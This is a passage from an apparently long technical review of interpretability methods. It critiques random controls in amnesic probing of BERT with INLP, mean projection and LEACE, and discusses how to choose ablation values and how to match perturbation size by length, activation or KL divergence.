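The fall grows with each increase in the number of randomly removed directions. Going from 35 directions to 240 adds about 2 points to the fall, and going from 240 to 675 adds about 30. INLP removes more directions per round for a property with many labels, which by itself makes that property's control more destructive. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues do not rank the properties by importance.

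Removing equal numbers of directions does not guarantee equal damage either. Random directions are almost certain to be independent, so removing 738 of them removes 738 dimensions, but INLP's directions may overlap. When INLP nominally removed 738 directions in the masked experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the number of independent dimensions in the data fell by only 425. If the same happened in the original experiment, the random control removed more of the space than INLP did, and 94% overstates how much of the dependency result came from generic damage.

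### A control with nothing left to compare

For dependency labels in the masked setting, INLP's count of removed directions reached 820, more than BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP and the removal of 820 random directions both reduced accuracy to 4.67% and gave a KL divergence of 7.77. The random vectors span the whole space, so projecting them out turns every representation into zero. The identical results suggest that INLP did the same, and Elazar and colleagues say that INLP removed all the information.

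When every representation is zero, the output layer receives the same input for every token, so it predicts the same word each time. The 4.67% is the share of tokens for which that word is correct. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got the same figure in the unmasked setting after removing 779 random directions, again more than the number of dimensions in the space.

Both interventions would have left accuracy at 4.67% whether BERT relied on dependency labels for every prediction or for none. Their equal accuracy therefore does not show that dependency information is insignificant for predicting words, even though the rule for reading the random control would imply that it does. The control is informative only if the interventions are compared before accuracy reaches this floor. Elazar and colleagues plotted accuracy after each round in the masked setting and found that it fell much more steeply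 under INLP than under random removal.

The unmasked dependency result comes close to the same limit. Random removal left performance at 12.31%, only 7.64 points above the floor, and INLP removed a further 5.26 points. That is a small part of the 87-point fall but about two-thirds of what remained to be lost. Random removal had already destroyed most of the performance in which a difference could have appeared, so its 94% share of the fall does not show that dependency information is unimportant.

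### What the gold labels restored

In the unmasked setting, adding the gold dependency labels and retraining the output layer raised accuracy from 7.05% to 73.78%. This recovered about three-quarters of the loss but left accuracy 20 points below the original. Under Elazar and colleagues' criterion, this means INLP had removed more than dependency information.

The cause of the recovery is harder to identify. In the masked experiment, the representations were zero, so the retrained layer had only the label to use, and it reached 20.35%. If the label helps about as much in the unmasked setting, most of the rise to 73.78% depended on information that INLP had left in the representations. The new output layer may have learned to use that information directly, or the label may have helped it choose between words that the information did not separate. Retraining the output layer without the labels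 would distinguish these explanations.

Retraining can make a large difference. *Null It Out* removed the gender directions found by 300 classifiers from BERT representations used to predict people's professions. After retraining, the profession classifier's accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 80.9% before the removal. This task is much easier than predicting a word from the whole vocabulary, so the figures do not carry over to word prediction, but they show that a layer trained on projected vectors can stay fairly accurate after many directions are removed.

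A full recovery should be judged against the accuracy of an intact representation that receives the same labels and retraining, rather than against the original accuracy. With gold labels for coarse part of speech, masked accuracy reached 59.79%, nearly 3 points higher than before the removal. Restoring the removed property should not make the model better than it was, so the surplus must come from retraining or from the labels, which reveal the hidden word's true part of speech where BERT could only infer it. A further check would be to give the labels to randomly damaged representations. If those recovered equally well, the recovery would not show that INLP had removed that property in particular.

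### Was the damage due to the specific information?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the damage is largely due to the specific information they removed, not just the loss of dimensions. They infer that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities are all important for predicting words.

The unmasked dependency result does not support this conclusion. Removing random directions produced 94% of the fall, and the gold labels did not restore the rest of the model's performance. For fine part of speech, random removal produced a little under half of the fall, which would support a weaker version of the claim. However, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not reproduce even that advantage over random removal when they repeated the experiment with INLP.

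The case is much stronger for coarse part of speech and named entities, where more than 85% of the fall exceeds the control in the unmasked setting. For coarse part of speech, the kinds of mistake BERT made are also telling. Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked results by the true part of speech of the hidden word:

| Hidden word | Intact accuracy (%) | After random removal (%) | After INLP (%) |
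|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

Determiners (such as "the" and "a") and conjunctions (such as "and" and "or") are small groups of words. Knowing that a missing word is a conjunction therefore leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. If BERT uses part of speech, removing that information should hurt predictions of conjunctions far more than predictions of nouns, and removing it with INLP did. Removing random directions had no comparable effect on conjunctions, but it reproduced nearly half of the modest damage that INLP did to predictions of nouns.

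BERT also began to put content words where function words belonged. In one case, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 3,982, up from 200. Losing part-of-speech information would produce this confusion, but general damage to the vectors would not necessarily do so.

In a further experiment, Elazar and colleagues made the interventions the same size by running INLP for 60 rounds each time. Each intervention erased one distinction, such as determiners against everything else. Erasing the determiner distinction lowered masked accuracy by 5.94 points, while the random controls lowered it by between 0.5 and 0.9. Erasing the noun distinction lowered it by 1.19 points and the adjective distinction by 1.03, barely more than random removal. Because the number of rounds was the same, these differences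 must come from the information in the erased directions.

Given these results, the loss of dimensions is unlikely to explain the coarse part-of-speech effect, but the effect may not come from part of speech itself. Determiners and conjunctions are also among the most frequent words in English, so a projection that removes part of speech may also remove information about word frequency, and comparison with the random control would not reveal this. Elazar and colleagues also found that INLP did more damage than random removal when it erased the arbitrary word labels of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, although less than when it erased the linguistic properties.

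## Does the conclusion survive a smaller intervention?

We could learn little about dependency labels from the first random control because INLP had removed so much of the space. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the six properties: dependency label, fine part of speech and coarse part of speech. They could not obtain the data for the other three. They used INLP first, then mean projection and LEACE, which remove only one direction per label.

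### Repeating the experiment with INLP

INLP needed more rounds this time, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to chance factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. For fine part of speech in the unmasked setting, it ran for 17 rounds instead of 13 and removed 765 directions instead of 585. The random control removed the same number. The table also gives the number of independent dimensions left after each intervention. For INLP, this comes from the ranks that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured. For the random control, it is 768 minus the number of directions removed, or zero if that is negative.

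| Setting and property | Directions removed | Dimensions left by INLP | Dimensions left by random removal | Accuracy after INLP (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, dependency label | 779 | 110 | 0 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Unmasked, fine part of speech | 765 | 122 | 3 | 14.6 | 4.86 |
| Unmasked, coarse part of speech | 240 | 541 | 528 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Masked, dependency label | 738 | 335 | 30 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
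| Masked, fine part of speech | 900 | 320 | 0 | 13.94 | 4.67 |
| Masked, coarse part of speech | 240 | 550 | 528 | 33.29 | 54.29 |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, random removal did more damage than INLP in both settings. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule for the random control, this leaves no evidence that BERT uses either property, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish the causal link. They still count the dependency result as a successful reproduction because accuracy was very low after both interventions in both studies. But the original argument relied on INLP doing more damage than random removal, and the reproduction found the opposite.

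The result reversed because removing 779 random directions turned every representation into zero, while INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them left 110 dimensions. *Null It Out* proves that classifiers from different rounds are perpendicular, so the overlap should lie within each round, among its 41 classifiers, one for each label.

The unmasked representations probably filled all 768 dimensions before any intervention, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a rank of 739. In all six runs with mean projection, the final rank is exactly 768 minus the number of directions removed. In one case, mean projection seems to raise the rank by 17, which no projection can do. The likely cause is the software, NumPy, which by default treats a dimension as empty if it is tiny compared with the largest one. Deleting the largest dimension lowers that threshold, so small dimensions start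 to count.

A fairer control would leave as many dimensions as INLP did. In the masked setting, that means removing 433 random directions for dependency labels and 448 for fine part of speech. Nobody reports those runs, but Elazar and colleagues found a masked accuracy of 54.55% after removing 240 random directions and 24.69% after removing 675. Accuracy under the fairer controls should fall between these figures, well above the 16.96% and 13.94% that remained after INLP. For dependency labels in the unmasked setting, the control would remove 658 random directions. Accuracy there was 56.47% after removing 585 and 12.31% after removing 738, so the control should again fall between the two figures, above the 8.74% that remained after INLP.

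So INLP probably did more damage than random removal of the same true size. For coarse part of speech, the only property for which the two interventions were nearly the same size, random removal took out slightly more dimensions than INLP and did much less harm. The reversed result is therefore no evidence that BERT ignores syntax. INLP's extra damage doesn't restore the original claim either, because INLP may have caused it by removing information correlated with the labels.

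### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why INLP needs so many rounds. The support vector machine it trains places its boundary according to the nearest points and largely ignores the rest. Projecting out the resulting direction mixes the two groups near the boundary, but most of each group may still lie on its own side.

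Mean projection uses every point. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations of the two groups, it removes the direction that joins them:

w = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖, h' = h − (w·h)w

The averages differ only along w, so projecting out w makes them equal. For a property with many labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compute one direction per label by subtracting the average of the other labels from that label's average, then project out all the directions at once. For dependency labels, this removes 41 directions, compared with 779 for INLP.

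Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried both methods on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. One mean projection stopped linear classifiers from recovering gender, while INLP took 10 to 15 rounds. Distances between word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity after INLP (a correlation of 0.489) than after mean projection (0.373), but adding random projections after the mean projection gave the same improvement. The result applies only in part here, because they measured word similarity rather than performance loss. It shows that INLP's later rounds can have effects that random directions reproduce, and that these effects can look like improvements.

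### LEACE

LEACE finds the map of the form r(h) = Ah + b that changes the representations least, measured by the average of ‖r(h) − h‖², subject to the constraint that no linear classifier can predict the property from r(h) better than a constant guess. The constraint applies to convex loss functions, which include the usual losses for training probes.

*LEACE* proves that this condition holds exactly when every label has the same average representation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average score over a label's tokens equals its score on the label's average representation. With a convex loss, the average loss over those tokens is at least the loss at that score. So if all labels share one average, no linear classifier can do better than the best one that gives every token the same score.

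Equal averages in turn mean zero covariance between each coordinate of the representation and each label. The smallest change that achieves this is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The terms apply from right to left:

- h − μ subtracts the average representation μ.
- W rescales the result so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated, which statisticians call whitening. It is the inverse square root of the representations' covariance matrix, or the pseudoinverse if some directions have no variance.
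- P keeps only the part that lies in the directions where the whitened representations covary with the labels. With k labels, there are at most k − 1 such directions.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening and returns that part to the original coordinates.

Subtracting the result from h removes the part of the representation that covaries with the property. Mean projection also equalises the averages of two groups, but it ignores correlations between coordinates. To see why they matter, suppose h = (z + n, n), where the property z is 1 or −1, the unrelated information n is 2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally common.

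| z, n | h | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| −1, 2 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1, −2 | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| −1, −2 | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

The two groups' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE uses the second coordinate, which reveals n, to subtract only z from the first. The average squared change is 5 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. A later layer that reads n from the first coordinate would fail after mean projection but still work after LEACE.

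### The smaller interventions against their controls

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy after the targeted intervention, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. The intact model scores 94.12% in the unmasked setting and 56.98% in the masked one.

| Setting and property | Directions removed | Mean projection (random control) | LEACE (random control) |
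|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, dependency label | 41 | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Unmasked, fine part of speech | 45 | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Unmasked, coarse part of speech | 12 | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |
| Masked, dependency label | 41 | 44.61 (56.70) | 48.20 (56.54) |
| Masked, fine part of speech | 45 | 34.20 (56.69) | 37.60 (56.58) |
| Masked, coarse part of speech | 12 | 48.56 (56.87) | 50.44 (56.74) |

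Random removal now lowers performance by less than half a percentage point in every case, so the controls stay far from the floor, and the targeted interventions do more damage for all three properties. In this sense Elazar and colleagues' conclusion holds, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing dependency labels with INLP lowered performance by 87 points in the original unmasked experiment, while erasing them with LEACE lowers it by 7.3. For coarse part of speech, the loss shrinks from 32 points to 4.

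Even some of the remaining loss may come from side effects. Probes trained after each of the two smaller interventions recovered dependency labels with 14.33% accuracy, but word prediction fell by twice as many points under mean projection as under LEACE. If the two methods removed the property about equally well, half of the loss under mean projection came from something else. Some of the loss under LEACE may also come from removing information that correlates with the labels.

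The losses also occur where removing part-of-speech information should cause them. Erasing coarse part of speech with INLP had lowered accuracy by 79 points on determiners, 16 on nouns and 10 on verbs. With LEACE, accuracy still fell by 68 points on determiners, but it did not fall on verbs and rose by about 1 point on nouns. The damage to content words therefore looks like a side effect of INLP. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only a few dozen determiners, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the contrast between determiners and verbs is large.

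The gold-label control gives a similar result. In the unmasked setting, retraining with gold dependency labels brought accuracy to 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE, but only to 87.06% after INLP. Elazar and colleagues found that intact representations also gain 3 to 4 points from the same labels and retraining, so full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97% to 98%. The smaller interventions, mean projection and LEACE, come close to that.

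Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead emphasise the gain after adding the labels, such as 96.47 points for LEACE on dependency labels. The score before adding them was 0.11%, although the same intervention left it at 86.82% in the main experiment. To add the labels, they had to alter the output layer, which then hardly worked until it was retrained. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from repairing that layer.

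### What linear erasure leaves behind

Mean projection and LEACE, like INLP, remove only linear traces of a property. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues used mean projection to erase gender from word vectors, a nonlinear classifier still recovered it with 81.6% accuracy, close to the 85% after INLP. A transformer's nonlinear layers may therefore continue to use the property. If performance drops only slightly, the erasure may have been incomplete, and we could underestimate how much the model relies on the property.

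Even a simple threshold can sometimes predict a property after LEACE. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 for three-quarters of nouns and −3 for the rest, and the signs are reversed for verbs. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but guessing "noun" whenever the coordinate is positive is right 75% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks members of one group above members of the other.

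Equal averages over all the data can also hide differences within parts of it. For example, a coordinate might be positive for women and negative for men among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, the overall averages for women and men are equal, but a layer with access to the profession can still recover the gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes overall erasure from erasure within each class of the task. Erasure can also have the opposite problem of removing information that the task needs. The paper describes a variant called SPLINCE that addresses this by preserving the covariance between the representation and the task's labels while equalising the overall averages.

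Averages are also sensitive to outliers. A few extreme tokens can pull a label's average away from most of its members, so that mean projection removes a direction that carries little information about the typical token. LEACE depends on the same averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on the smaller side. They prove that it gives nearly the best possible worst-case protection, but computing it requires too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

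Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run on three properties of BERT, a model from 2018. *LEACE* repeats the amnesic experiment on each layer of BERT in turn, with 18 part-of-speech tags, before offering some evidence from other models. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, changed little before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. The two methods would therefore give a researcher different answers about where BERT uses part of speech.

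*LEACE* then erases part of speech at every layer, because later layers can rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. It fits an erasure at the first layer, passes the edited representations to the next layer, fits a new erasure to the representations there, and so on to the last layer. The table gives the loss for four of the seven language models in bits per byte of text (higher is worse). SAL, another erasure method, also removes all linear traces, but it doesn't subtract the average or adjust for correlations between coordinates.

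| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* treats the gap between random and targeted erasure as strong evidence that these models rely on part of speech. The last column is a reason for caution. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on Pythia's data, and Pythia 12B does worse than that after LEACE. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use the rest of the context, so some of the damage must have another cause, which the random control, at 0.63, does not reveal.

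In LLaMA 7B, SAL raises the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raises it by 1.04. Since both methods remove all linear traces of part of speech, *LEACE* infers that SAL does more collateral damage. If that inference is right, at least 1.51 of SAL's 2.55 bits come from the way it edits the vectors.

### The same choice in ablation

Researchers who ablate whole components also have to choose what to insert in their place. An ordinary projection sets the coordinate along a direction to zero, so it is a zero ablation of that direction. LEACE is closer to a mean ablation, because in whitened coordinates it sets the targeted part of every representation to its average.

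The choice of replacement matters at least as much for attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Janson tested how GPT-2-small completes a sentence with the right name. They replaced each component's output in six ways and compared how much each replacement raised the loss. One of the six, counterfactual ablation, uses the component's output on the same sentence with different random names, which preserves everything except the identity of the names.

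| Replacement value | Damage relative to the best constant, median component | Agreement with counterfactual ablation (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Output on a random other input | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Average over counterfactual inputs | 3.2 times | 0.833 |
| Average over ordinary inputs | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Output on a counterfactual input | 1.1 times | 1 |
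| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The correlations show that using zeros as the replacement value changes the ranking of the components considerably, as well as the scale. Agreement with counterfactual ablation is a reasonable but not definitive standard. Li and Janson point out that the counterfactual replacement depends on the original sentence, so it may give away information that helps the model, and that many tasks have no natural counterfactual.

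They prefer to replace the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss, a method they call optimal ablation. They find this constant by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

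Replacing a component's output with the best constant can make the component look less important than it is. The constant contains no information about the individual sentence, but Li and Janson fit it to the task, so it can supply whatever the task's sentences have in common. If a head normally signals that the next word should be a name, a constant can provide that signal in full. The head will then seem unnecessary, even though the model depends on it in text where only some words are names. Optimal ablation therefore measures how much the component helps the model tell the task's inputs apart.

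The replacement value also affects judgements about circuits. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applies the same idea to representations with "mnestic" probing, which deletes every dimension except those a probe selects. Because these tests remove most of the model or the vector, the inserted values can do a lot of damage. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the names task, Li and Janson found that KL divergence from the intact model was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with replacement from random inputs.

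Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. With mean, random-input or counterfactual replacement, Li and Janson's search algorithm found smaller circuits whose KL divergence was 84% to 85% lower, so the handmade circuit looks poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's. Some of this difference may come from the fitted constants, because a separate vector for every ablated component gives the model many new parameters trained on the task.

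The results of causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores facts, also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. A researcher corrupts the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", usually with random noise, then restores one part of the model to its original state and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. When Li and Janson used noise in GPT-2-XL, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. When they replaced the subject with an optimised constant instead, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. But for groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

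## How should the size of a perturbation be measured and matched?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues paired each erasure with a random control that removed the same number of directions. This is easy to do, but two interventions that each remove 41 directions can still differ in how far they move the vectors and how strongly they affect later layers. Researchers can match another quantity instead, and their choice can change the conclusion.

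| Yardstick | What the control equalises | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions or components | How many the intervention removes | How much each one holds, and how far later layers depend on it |
| Length of the change | The distance between the old vector and the new one | How strongly the model reacts along each direction |
| Relative length | That distance as a share of a typical representation's length | The model's reaction, and which tokens count as typical |
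| Activation removed | How much of the vector, or of its features' activation, disappears | Whether the missing part carried information or was a constant |
| KL divergence on unrelated prompts | The average movement of the output probabilities | The length of the change, and which prompts and words account for the movement |

### Counting heads, weights and activations

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, matched their control to the intervention by the number of attention heads removed. For each of five linguistic properties, they searched GPT-2-small's 144 heads for the 96 that best preserved the model's ability to predict the property, removed them, and tested the model on ordinary text with the remaining 48. For the control, they removed 96 heads at random. The intact model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) was 3.42.

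| Heads removed | Loss | Rise | Share of the rise that random removal reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.94 | 3.52 | – |
| Semantic role | 7.04 | 3.62 | 97% |
| Phrase type | 7.17 | 3.75 | 94% |
| Part of speech | 7.21 | 3.79 | 93% |
| Coreference | 7.39 | 3.97 | 89% |
| Named entity | 7.64 | 4.22 | 83% |

Li and colleagues conclude that all five properties are useful for predicting text, with named entities the most important. But the effect of removing a property's heads exceeds that of random removal by only 0.10 to 0.70, and a difference of 0.10 means little unless it is larger than the variation among random sets of heads. They argue that removing the same number of heads each time controls for the amount of information removed, although heads differ in how much information they carry. They also acknowledge that removing a property's heads may remove other information.

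*House of Cards* (2024) reports an extreme case, though it involves a model's weights rather than its representations. It identifies a small group of "massive" weights in one layer, about 41,000 of them in Llama-3-8B. Zeroing only these weights did far more damage than zeroing all the others in the same matrices, even though the others were several thousand times as numerous.

Individual activations are just as uneven. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the representations of a short sentence contain about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2, but up to four have sizes from about 480 to 2,600. These always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear cut average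 accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm.

That comparison matches the number of activations changed but not the distance the representations move. Zeroing the four massive activations moves them by a total of about 3,200, while zeroing four median ones moves them by 0.4. This difference in distance does not fully explain the difference in effect, however. Sun and colleagues also set the massive activations to their average values, and accuracy stayed at 68.94%. Across inputs, the largest massive activation typically lies about 140 from its average, so this harmless change was still hundreds of times larger than zeroing the median activations. They conclude that the massive activations act as constants on which later layers rely. Zeroing removes those constants, while averaging removes only small variations around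 them.

The same intervention can also have different effects in different models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations severely damaged LLaMA-2-7B, moderately damaged Falcon-7B, and barely affected Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear indicator of which models the intervention would damage.

### Length and relative length

The length of a change is the distance between the old vector and the new one. Steering that adds αv, where v has length one, moves every token's vector by |α|. Erasure that projects out a direction w, also of length one, moves a token's vector h by |w·h|, which varies from token to token. A length-matched control for erasure should therefore move each token's vector as far as the erasure moved it, rather than move all vectors by the average distance.

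A length of 5 is a large change to a vector of length 10 and a small change to one of length 100. Because typical lengths vary between layers and models, Raj divides the length of the steering vector by the average length of an unsteered representation at the same layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / average ‖x‖

Massive activations can distort this average. Suppose that 99 tokens have representations of length 20 and one has a representation of length 3,000. The average is about 50, so a perturbation with η = 0.2 has length 10, which is half the length of an ordinary representation. Using the median length would avoid this problem, but it would not remove the influence of outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them in the coordinates that hold massive activations.

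Perturbations of equal relative length can also have several times the effect at one layer that they have at another. Raj steered each of seven behaviours at η = 0.2, at seven depths in each of four models, and measured how far the other six behaviours moved. The average shift in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths, though these figures measure shifts in behaviour rather than losses in performance.

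### Activation removed

A researcher can measure the size of an ablation or erasure by how much of the representation it removes. Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional representation removes k/d of its squared length on average, but removing k targeted directions may remove much more or much less. A large part of a vector's length can also carry little information. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations account for nearly all of the length of the first token's representation, yet they are almost the same in every sentence.

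Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured one intervention in several ways. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same internal features when it answers directly as when it first reasons in writing. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features active in each case, subtracted the shared features from the representation during a direct answer, and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer. This measure is similar to performance loss, except that the model's answer may be wrong.

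Subtracting an equal number of random unshared features had almost no effect, and a control that matched the length of the subtracted vector also had almost none. But subtracting an equal number of the most active features lowered the probability slightly more than subtracting the shared ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that shared features matter nearly as much as the strongest ones, even though nobody chose them for their strength. However, the two sets may largely overlap, because a strongly active feature is more likely to be active in both cases. The controls matched by number would then show only that weak features matter less than strong ones. The length-matched control is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model reacts to each vector of that length.

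### Why equal length is not equal damage

The reaction can be calculated for small changes. Suppose that an intervention changes the logit of each word v by δ(v). If p gives the word probabilities before the intervention and E stands for an average weighted by p, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ]

When δ is small, this is approximately half the variance of δ. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states the same result for steering. If an intervention raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities change only when the logits of some plausible words rise relative to those of others.

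For a small step of length c along a direction v, the logit changes are proportional to c, so their variance is proportional to c². Therefore

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the output probabilities change with movement in each direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that this holds at any layer, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change's size. They calculate F by tracing how a change at that layer passes through the remaining layers to the output.

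If a representation has two coordinates and F = diag(100, 1), a small step along the first axis produces 100 times as much KL divergence in the output as an equal step along the second.

| Direction | KL at length 0.1 | Length needed for a KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Second axis | ½ × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005 | 0.45 |

At equal length, a targeted intervention along the first axis causes 100 times the KL divergence of a control along the second. This difference would appear even if neither axis were related to the target property. The control has to be ten times as long as the intervention to cause equal divergence.

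In GPT-2-small, Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by a factor of about ten million between the most and least sensitive directions. The effective rank of F, a measure of how many directions account for most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, although they had to approximate F using only 50 directions.

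A random control matched for length usually changes the model's output less than a targeted intervention along sensitive dimensions. The average value of vᵀFv over random directions is the average sensitivity of all the dimensions. If 10 dimensions out of 1,000 have a sensitivity of 100 and the rest have none, random directions have an average sensitivity of 1. A targeted direction within the sensitive 10 then causes about 100 times as much KL divergence as the average random direction of the same length.

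The formula can fail badly for larger changes. Suppose the model has only two words to choose from and an intervention raises the logit of the second word:

| Probabilities before | Rise in logit | KL from the formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 50% and 50% | 5 | 3.13 | 1.81 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 99% and 1% | 5 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The formula overestimates the divergence when the model is undecided and underestimates it when the model is confident. In the last row, the second word's probability has risen from 1% to 60%, so the model's answer has changed. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* also notes that the formula is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true KL divergence. Researchers matching an intervention of ordinary size therefore have to run the model to measure the divergence.

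### Which random vectors?

Unequal sensitivity explains much of a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a representation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed GPT-2-small's predictions much more than adding a random vector of the same length as the reconstruction error. This suggested that the autoencoders made unusually harmful errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with better random vectors, using about 2 million tokens.

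Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real representations vary much more along some directions than others. To reflect this, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two other representations, which were either real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At equal length, these differences disturbed the output more than Gurnee's vectors did. Differences between random representations disturbed it about as much as differences between real ones.

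With the new controls, the autoencoder errors no longer looked unusual at layer 6, where their average KL divergence was nearly the same as the controls'. Results at other layers varied considerably. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) summarises this work as showing that the effect disappears under a better random baseline, but that claim is stronger than what Lee and Heimersheim report.

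They also found a flaw in an earlier control, which moved each representation towards another one. This partly deletes the original representation, because the direction of movement includes the negative of the original vector. The control disturbed the output more than a perturbation of the same length along the difference between two unrelated representations. Such a control both adds a disturbance and removes information, so it can make a targeted intervention look harmless by comparison.

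### Matching on output disruption

The most direct way to deal with unequal sensitivity is to adjust each control's length until it disturbs the output as much as the targeted intervention does. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) run each direction on neutral prompts and search for the strength that gives an average KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. In a related approach, *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) sets a steering vector's length by calculating a limit on how far the vector can move the output probabilities.

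Luo and colleagues show what remains free after the match. If κ is the matched KL divergence, s is a behaviour score, and ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest, then for small changes

change in s ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the change in score depends on how well v points towards the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs the output. In the two-coordinate example, let ∇s = (10, 1). At a length of 0.1, steering along the first axis changes the score by 1 and along the second by 0.1, so the first looks ten times as effective. When both directions cause a KL divergence of 0.1, each changes the score by 0.45, so the first axis's apparent advantage came entirely from the output's greater sensitivity to it.

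A match on KL divergence holds only for the prompts and number of tokens used to make it. Two vectors that change the next-word probabilities equally may produce very different text 16 words later. An average KL divergence of 0.1 can also mean 0.1 on every prompt, or 1.0 on a tenth of them and zero on the rest. A control along an insensitive direction must be longer to reach the same KL divergence, so it may push the representation further outside its normal range and cause effects on the test task that did not appear on the neutral prompts.

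### Raj's three controls

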